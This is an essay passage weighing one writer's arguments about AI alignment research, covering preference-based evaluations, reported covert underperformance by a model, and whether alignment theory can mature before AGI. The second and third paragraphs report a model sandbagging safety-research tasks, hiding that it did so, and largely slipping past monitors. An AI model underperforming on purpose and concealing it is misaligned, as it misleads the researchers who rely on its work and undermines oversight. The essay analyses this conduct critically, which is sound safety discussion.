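Both tests use human preferences as the standard, which is a problem if the humans are wrong. An AI that disagreed with most safety researchers might have bad judgment or might have noticed something they missed. The graders of *TASTE* discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, which should remove careless errors but not mistakes that the whole field shares. As AI improves, a low score on this kind of test will become harder to interpret.

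Larsen worried more about deception than ability, and the clearest evidence on deception comes from OpenAI's own *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was described as AI capabilities research, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Astra didn't disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two conditions.

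OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning. This fits Larsen's preference for models trained only to predict text, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The motive looks different from the one Larsen feared, because Astra's worse performance was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

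For someone relying on the research, the motive matters less than it might seem. If a model does only 60% of what it could and its output doesn't disclose this, a promising safety method can look like a dead end. On a task with a benchmark, someone would eventually notice that other models do better, but if nobody else has solved the problem, the low result might become the accepted answer. One documented case shows that Larsen was right to ask how OpenAI would detect this kind of behavior, though it isn't enough to show that automated safety research will fail.

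### Whether theory can arrive in time

Larsen gave infra-Bayesianism and similar theory less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, assuming AGI was about ten years away. A little over four of those years have passed, and AI progress since then supports Larsen's verdict by making a long wait for AGI look less likely. AI's progress in mathematics, however, could help the theorists. Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to do for more than a century, and Lean has checked the proof.

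That proof isn't evidence that alignment theory has sped up. Someone would have to show that theorists are using AI to settle questions on their own agendas, and that the answers bring the theory closer to real neural networks. Until someone does, the effect on Larsen's estimate is a matter of judgment.

AI is most likely to help where theorists have already stated a precise problem. Kosoy's agenda needs proofs that certain agents learn well, and the Alignment Research Center has a conjecture about when a network's behavior must have an explanation. An AI could try to prove or refute these statements, and a program like Lean could check the result. Even a refutation could save a small team years of work on an idea that can't succeed.

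Much of the work in agent foundations comes before that stage. Researchers are still trying to decide what it means for a system to have a goal, or when two systems share a concept. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "goal", but not that the definition fits a trained language model. A proof might show whether Kosoy's PreDCA plan gives a trained system the right goals, once someone has stated the question precisely enough. But it couldn't settle whether people should accept a theory that requires an AI to value more running programs, even when they contain suffering.

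Even a large speedup might not be enough, because the same AI could also bring AGI sooner. Suppose a theory needed another 30 years of work at its 2022 pace, and AI made that work five times as fast, so that it took six years. If AI also brought AGI in four years, the theory would still be two years late. Larsen's estimate depended on the gap between the date the theory would be finished and the date AGI would arrive, so updating it requires estimating AI's effect on both.

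Larsen's exception for "serial" thought is also relevant here. Running thousands of copies of an AI wouldn't necessarily help with such a problem, but an AI that thinks faster than a person, or takes fewer wrong turns, might. The first convincing evidence of this would probably be an AI finding a better definition of something like agency, which theorists then adopt because it lets them say something new about trained networks. If that happened well before AGI, Larsen's reason for pessimism would no longer hold, although whoever built the AGI would still have to use the theory.
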